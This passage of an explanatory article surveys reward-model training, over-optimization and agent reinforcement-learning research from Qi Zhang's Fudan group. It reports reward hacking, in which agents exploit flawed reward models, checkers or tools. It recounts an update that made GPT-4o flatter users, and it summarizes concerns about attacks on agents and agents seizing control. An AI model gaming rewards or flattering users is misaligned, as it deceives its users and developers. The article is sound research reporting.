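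With reward models trained on corrected data, PPO stayed stable even without the KL penalty that the team had called critical in its 2023 report. This seems to contradict the earlier finding, but the two are consistent if the penalty mainly compensates for an unreliable reward model. A stable run can still end in reward hacking, as some of the 2023 runs did. The team evidently did not conclude that the penalty was unnecessary, since Wang and colleagues still include it in their objective.

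### Judging unfamiliar answers

The second problem would remain even if every label were correct. Dou and colleagues demonstrated it by sampling two answers from the policy model for each of 1,000 prompts and measuring the difference in reward. As PPO went on, the differences clustered more closely together. The reward model was becoming less able to distinguish between the new answers, so its scores provided less and less useful signal for training.

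In Part II the team tried contrastive learning, which trains a network's internal representations as well as its scores. One version passes the same answer through the network twice, with different parts switched off at random. Training then pulls the two representations together and pushes them away from those of other answers. Another version applies the same training to the difference between the representations of the chosen and rejected answers. The team hoped that a model better at distinguishing answers would also work better on new ones.

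The usual way to keep a reward model up to date is to collect new human labels after each round of training, as Meta did for Llama 2. MetaRM instead uses new, unlabeled answers together with the original preference pairs. Each training step has four parts.

1. The policy model writes k answers, s_1 to s_k, to the same prompt. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm calculates how far apart the scores are: J = (2/k²) × the sum of σ(|r(s_i) − r(s_j)|) over all pairs of answers.
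2. The algorithm adjusts a temporary copy of the reward model to make J larger, so that the copy separates the new answers more sharply.
3. It computes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss of this copy on a batch of the original, labelled pairs.
4. It works out which change would reduce that loss, and applies the change to the original reward model instead of the copy.

Using the copy changes how much the reward model learns from each labelled pair. According to Dou and colleagues' derivation, a pair counts for more if learning from it also helps separate the scores of the new answers, and for less if it brings them closer together. The risk is that J grows whenever the scores spread out, even if the better answers don't score higher. The only information about which answers are better comes from the old pairs, so the method depends on what the model learns from them also applying to the new answers.

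The tests used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and repeated the cycle of MetaRM and PPO for several rounds. On harmlessness, human raters preferred the result to the SFT model on 48% of prompts after one round and 72% after three, while losses fell from 20% to 6%. Helpfulness also peaked in the third round, with 69% wins and 2% losses. Summaries of Reddit posts peaked in the fourth, with 77% wins and 16% losses. Results on all three tasks got worse in the round after their peak, so MetaRM delays the point at which further training does harm but does not remove it.

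Human raters preferred MetaRM to ordinary PPO by 58% to 18% on harmlessness, 67% to 5% on helpfulness and 54% to 27% on summaries. MetaRM also beat direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The margin over DPO was narrowest on harmlessness, at 53% to 33%. These comparisons somewhat overstate MetaRM's advantage because they use its best round on each task. Dou and colleagues also trained MetaRM on one set of preferences and tested it on prompts from others, and reported that it could still detect subtle differences between answers.

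### Noisy preferences and reward hacking since 2024

The Bradley–Terry loss is still the most common way to train a reward model, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Researchers have proposed many changes to it, such as adding a margin, but none has become standard. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns at larger scale, which is a reason to doubt results from 7-billion-parameter models. *APLOT* (2025) still uses a margin, which it sets by measuring how much the distributions of the chosen and rejected answers differ, and reports better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

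Label smoothing has fared better, perhaps because it adds almost no work. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, includes it as an option for DPO, in the same form as the Fudan team's formula and for the same reason, uncertainty about the labels. Other groups have also let trained models correct their own data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reviews other groups' work that gradually moves labels towards what the reward model has learned, and cites two studies in which groups of reward models reduced reward hacking.

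Another way to deal with unreliable annotators is to use fewer of them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing body of work that uses language models to supply the preferences, because they are cheaper than people and often agree with them. Wei Shen and Songyang Gao worked on both the survey and the earlier Fudan report, for which the team used GPT-4 only to check its labels and judge its results.

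Correcting labels has a limit, however. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where a reward model does badly on new examples, from over-optimization, where the policy model gets better at earning reward but the reward is the wrong target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard demonstration in 2023. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As the policy model trained against a small reward model, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the large one rose and then fell.

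OpenAI ran into over-optimization in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse almost anything they said. As Lambert recounts, the training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the other rewards. The new model did well on standard tests and users in trials preferred it, though some expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days. Measuring preference strength would probably not have caught the problem, because the users who gave a thumbs-up to flattery presumably liked it. Their ratings would then have been consistent, and a group of reward models would have learned them with confidence.

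Newer methods therefore monitor the policy model as well as the data. Miao and colleagues train a reward model to compress each answer into a small representation that keeps only what helps to predict human preference. In their experiments, answers that exploited the reward model appeared as outliers, far from the SFT model's answers. They deduct reward for such answers and treat the share of outliers as a warning that developers can use to decide when to stop training. They also argue that the usual KL penalty restricts the policy model too much because it acts on every token.

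In *Lecture 10*, Lambert says that rewards from a program that checks the result, as in mathematics, are much less prone to over-optimization. The training recipes for two prominent Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty. When Lambert and his colleagues trained an agent to use a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. Models trained on tasks with checkable results still sometimes hack the reward by exploiting the checking program or their tools instead of solving the problem.

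## Agents, newer reward models and stated views on safety

An LLM agent takes a series of actions to reach a goal, such as clicking through a website or running a program, so its mistakes can do more direct damage than a chatbot's bad text. Two months after the first RLHF report, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023) surveyed research on these agents in *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*. Ten of the survey's 29 authors share first authorship, and Zhang is a corresponding author with Zhiheng Xi and Tao Gui. Xi went on to lead much of the group's work on agents. The bibliography site csauthors.net lists the survey and three later papers with Xi as first author (*AgentGym*, *AgentGym-RL* and *AgentPRM*) under the Qi Zhang who received his doctorate from Fudan in 2009.

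The survey divides an agent into three parts. The brain, which is mainly a language model, stores memories and knowledge, and also reasons and plans. The perception module takes in text, images, sound and other input. The action module writes text, calls tools or controls a physical body. For example, an agent that books a restaurant table might use perception to read the restaurant's website, the brain to choose a time and the action module to fill in the form.

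Each part of an agent is open to attack. Xi and colleagues pointed out that an input designed to fool a language model leads only to wrong text, whereas the same kind of input could make an agent do something destructive. An attacker might alter an image that the agent sees or the instructions for a tool that it uses. They recommended training agents on such attacks and having people supervise them. They also worried that language models invent facts, absorb biases and express certainty poorly. Among other remedies, they suggested process supervision, which gives a model feedback on its individual steps. The group later developed this for agents.

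The survey also discusses how criminals could use agents for fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks or terrorism. The authors called for strict regulation before deployment and for agents that recognize and refuse threatening requests. They expected agents to threaten jobs and cited calls for education and safety nets. They also warned that agents more intelligent than people might try to seize control of the world. To prevent this, they wrote, researchers must thoroughly understand how powerful agents work before developing them. That would be very difficult, since they also describe neural networks as black boxes, and they did not explain how to do it.

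### AgentGym and AgentGym-RL

Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024) built *AgentGym*, a platform where agents can practice 89 types of task in 14 environments. They can shop on a simulated website, do household chores in a text-based world, play Wordle or carry out science experiments. Zhang is again a corresponding author with Xi and Gui.

The team's training method, AgentEvol, starts with imitation and then lets the agent learn from its own successes.

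1. The team fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 6,130 successful runs, collected from people and from strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo.
2. The resulting agent tries a larger set of tasks, many of them new to it.
3. The environment scores each run. Anything short of full success counts as failure.
4. The team trains the initial model again on the new successes and the original runs.
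5. The improved agent returns to step 2, for four rounds in all.

The team chose this method because it thought ordinary reinforcement learning took too much computation and was too unstable for long tasks. For comparison, it trained another agent by imitation alone on a larger set of 14,485 expert runs. AgentEvol did better than this agent in seven of the eleven environments, tied in one and did worse in three. On household chores, AgentEvol raised the success rate from 77.5% to 88%, while the comparison agent reached 83%. On science experiments, however, it scored 38, against 74 for the comparison agent.

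AgentEvol brought no improvement on Wordle or mazes, where the starting agent succeeded 12% of the time. An agent that rarely succeeds provides little to learn from, yet on tasks with a film database, the success rate still rose from 5% to 60%. Exploring new tasks was important, as the shopping score was 70 instead of 77 when the team limited practice to the tasks used for imitation.

The trained agent also beat GPT-4 Turbo on the shopping tasks, by 76.5% to 15.5%. This mostly shows the value of practice, because GPT-4 Turbo had no special training in these environments. GPT-4 Turbo still won on Wordle, by 88% to 12%.

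Fifteen months later, the group returned to reinforcement learning and dropped the imitation stage. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the platform and supports PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms. Rui Zheng, Junjie Ye and researchers at ByteDance also worked on the paper, and Zhang, Gui and Xi are the corresponding authors.

The team found that the number of turns an agent may take affects whether training is stable. On search tasks, the performance of agents allowed ten turns improved quickly and then collapsed, while agents allowed five were stable but stopped improving. The team's solution, ScalingInter-RL, starts with a low limit and raises it in phases, so the agent learns basic skills before it attempts long explorations.

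This method raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 42% to 91% on a crafting game, from 19% to 38% on search and from 10% to 26% on copies of real websites. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 93%, 49.5% and 34% on the same tasks. The small model beat o3 at following instructions in a simple grid world, 96.7% to 94.4%. The abstract's statement that the agents "match or surpass commercial models" is true of some tasks and some commercial models, but not of o3 on search or the web.

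Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than the rising turn limit. With an ordinary limit, the same model reached 89% on the crafting game, 34% on search and 22% on the websites, so the rising limit added only two to four points. The website scores are consistent with a test of 50 tasks, in which case four points would be two tasks. Gains were largest in simulated worlds with clear rules, such as science experiments, where the score rose from 1.5 to 50.5.

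### AgentPRM: promise and progress

In these environments the reward comes at the end of a run, so if an agent fails after twenty actions, the reward does not show which one caused the failure. A process reward model addresses this by scoring the intermediate steps. In mathematics, it can score each step as correct or incorrect, but an agent's actions are harder to classify. A wrong click may do no harm if the agent can go back, and an agent posting a comment may first have to leave the page to log in.

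*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025), on which Zhang is a corresponding author, therefore judges actions by two other qualities, promise and progress. (*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, from earlier that year, introduced another method with the same name.) Promise is the probability that the agent will eventually succeed after taking an action. Progress is the change in that probability since the previous action, or Q_t − Q_{t−1}, where Q_t is the promise of action t.

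The reward model's own estimate of promise is M_t. Training minimizes the average over all actions of

loss = ½(M_t − Q_t)² + β[(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q_t − Q_{t−1})]²,

where β sets the weight of the progress term and was 1 in the experiments. Suppose that the true promise of two successive actions is 0.3 and 0.5. A model that estimates 0.4 and 0.6 is wrong about both, but it gets the progress of 0.2 right, so the second term is zero. A model that estimates 0.4 and 0.4 makes errors of the same size but misses the progress, and the second term adds 0.04. Perfect estimates of promise would make the second term unnecessary. Its purpose is to discourage the errors that make a useful action look pointless.

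The team has to estimate Q because its true values are unknown. A common method restarts the task from every step several times (16 in this comparison) and labels the step as good if any attempt succeeds. AgentPRM instead uses 16 complete runs per task and estimates each step's value with the weighted sum of errors that PPO uses for advantages. On the shopping tasks, the restart method used 1.9 times as many tokens and led to a lower score, 70.5 against 76.

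The team tested the reward models by using them to guide a search. At each turn, the agent proposed several actions for each partial run it had kept, and the reward model selected which to continue. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent with the widest search, which kept eight partial runs and tried eight actions from each. The first column of scores is for an agent trained by imitation and run without a search.

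| Task | Imitation only | Outcome reward model | Promise-only model | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 46.0 | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| Grid world | 67.4 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Crafting game | 29.8 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

Each test had only 90 to 100 tasks, so the small lead in the grid world could be chance, but the lead on shopping is too large to be chance. Removing the progress term lowered AgentPRM's scores, which supports the idea behind the term. When the team used the reward models in PPO training, AgentPRM gave steadier and larger improvements than the alternatives.

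A wider search sometimes made results worse. With a smaller agent on the shopping tasks, widening the search lowered the score from 19.5 to 8 under the outcome reward model but raised it from 30.5 to 62.5 under AgentPRM. Xi and colleagues suggest that reward hacking may be one reason for such declines. The more actions an agent tries, the more likely it is to find one that a flawed reward model overrates, so reward hacking can be a problem even when the agent is not being trained.

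### AgentV-RL: checking in both directions

A reward model can also work as an agent. In *AgentV-RL*, Jiazheng Zhang, Ziche Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to investigate a mathematical solution before judging it. Xi shares first authorship, Gui is the corresponding author, and Qi Zhang is a co-author, listed with a Fudan address.

Some earlier reward models also write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but they do it in one pass. A plausible mistake in the solution may lead them to the wrong conclusion. AgentV-RL divides the work between two agents. The forward agent starts from the problem, plans a list of checks and tests whether each step justifies the next. The backward agent starts from the final answer and checks that it meets every condition in the problem. Both can run Python code to check calculations.

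Suppose a problem asks for a positive number, and a solution correctly solves an equation but gives the negative root. Every step may follow from the one before, so the forward agent could miss the mistake. The backward agent should catch the error when it compares the answer with the question.

One 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learns both roles. The team first fine-tuned it on 15,000 examples in which a language model had checked a solution and reached the right verdict. They then trained it with GRPO on another 50,000 samples, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

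In the main test, another model wrote 128 solutions to each problem and the reward model picked one. The table shows the percentage of problems where the chosen solution was correct.

| Reward model | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before this training | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
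| AgentV-RL, 4 billion | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |

AgentV-RL scored highest on three of the four tests. The abstract reports a lead of 25.2 points over the best outcome reward models, but that figure compares it with Skywork-V2, which scored 53.8 on MATH500, below INF-ORM. A comparison with the same Qwen3 model without the method is fairer, and shows an improvement of 6.6 points on MATH500 and about 17 on AIME. Qwen's process reward model was also a stronger baseline, and it scored highest on GSM8K.

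A full check took 323 seconds on average in the team's test, compared with 119 for the original model, and used more than three times as many tokens. Either agent alone took about half as long as the pair and was still competitive. After one round of rewriting with the model's feedback, accuracy on MATH500 reached 84.2%, compared with 80% with feedback from the original Qwen3 model. A second round raised the MATH500 score but lowered the AIME score from 40% to 33.3%.

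### GRPO and the division of credit

GRPO, the algorithm behind AgentV-RL, calculates advantages by comparing answers to the same prompt. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a robotics paper that uses the algorithm, gives the advantage of answer i as

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If the model checks a solution four times and only one verdict is right, the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1. Their mean is −0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.87, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The algorithm then updates the model with the same clipping as PPO. AgentV-RL discards a group if all its attempts get the same reward, because there is nothing to compare.

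GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. When a correct solution includes a pointless detour, GRPO therefore reinforces the detour as much as the crucial step. In *RLPgR* (2026), Shaofan Liu, Tingyi Yang and colleagues, including Shihan Dou, Xi, Ye, Gui, Huang and Zhang, try to divide the credit more carefully.

RLPgR groups the steps of an answer into milestones, each with an intermediate result that can be checked separately. It then builds a graph of which milestones depend on which others, and multiplies each milestone's advantage by a factor based on the milestone's place in the graph. If the answer's advantage is 1.73, a factor of 1.1 raises it to 1.90 and a factor of 0.9 lowers it to 1.56.

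The factors stay within narrow limits and cannot change the sign of an advantage. This guards against reward hacking, because a model cannot be rewarded for impressive intermediate steps if its final answer is wrong. The drawback is that good steps in a failed answer are still penalized, though less strongly.

On five mathematics benchmarks, the team found RLPgR "competitive with" strong methods that reward outcomes or steps, a modest result given the extra work of building the graphs. To reduce that work, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to build the graphs, using examples from a proprietary model.

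Dependencies may be more useful where software can trace them directly. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that use a computer terminal, by tracking which commands read what earlier commands wrote. It reports gains of 4.3 to 14.5 points over GRPO in eight settings. Zhang's group tried a different correction in *MM-Doc-R1* (2026), for agents that answer questions about long documents. Jiahang Lin and colleagues compare each run mainly with similar runs instead of with all runs equally, and report improvements over GRPO of 5% and 6.1% with two Qwen3 models.

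### Safety research and stated views

The survey's warnings about misuse and loss of control are the joint position of 29 authors. Zhang himself signed the preface to the 2023 textbook, where he raised more practical concerns about RLHF, such as unstable training.

Zhang has also co-written research on how safety measures fail. His csauthors.net entry lists *Shadow Alignment* (2023), about how easily people can undo a model's safety training, and *EasyJailbreak* (2024), a framework for attacks that make models answer requests they should refuse. *SafeAligner* (2024) is about defending against such attacks. *ToolSword* (2024) examines safety problems in models that use tools, one of the survey's main concerns about agents.

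The survey describes LLMs as potential "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, AI with a broad range of human-level abilities, but leaves open whether LLM agents would lead there. Later joint papers give more specific reasons for caution. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to data contamination, where test questions have leaked into a model's training data. In *MulDimIF* (2026), Ye and colleagues tested 18 models on instructions with several kinds of constraint, and average accuracy fell from 81% at the easiest level to 37% at the hardest.
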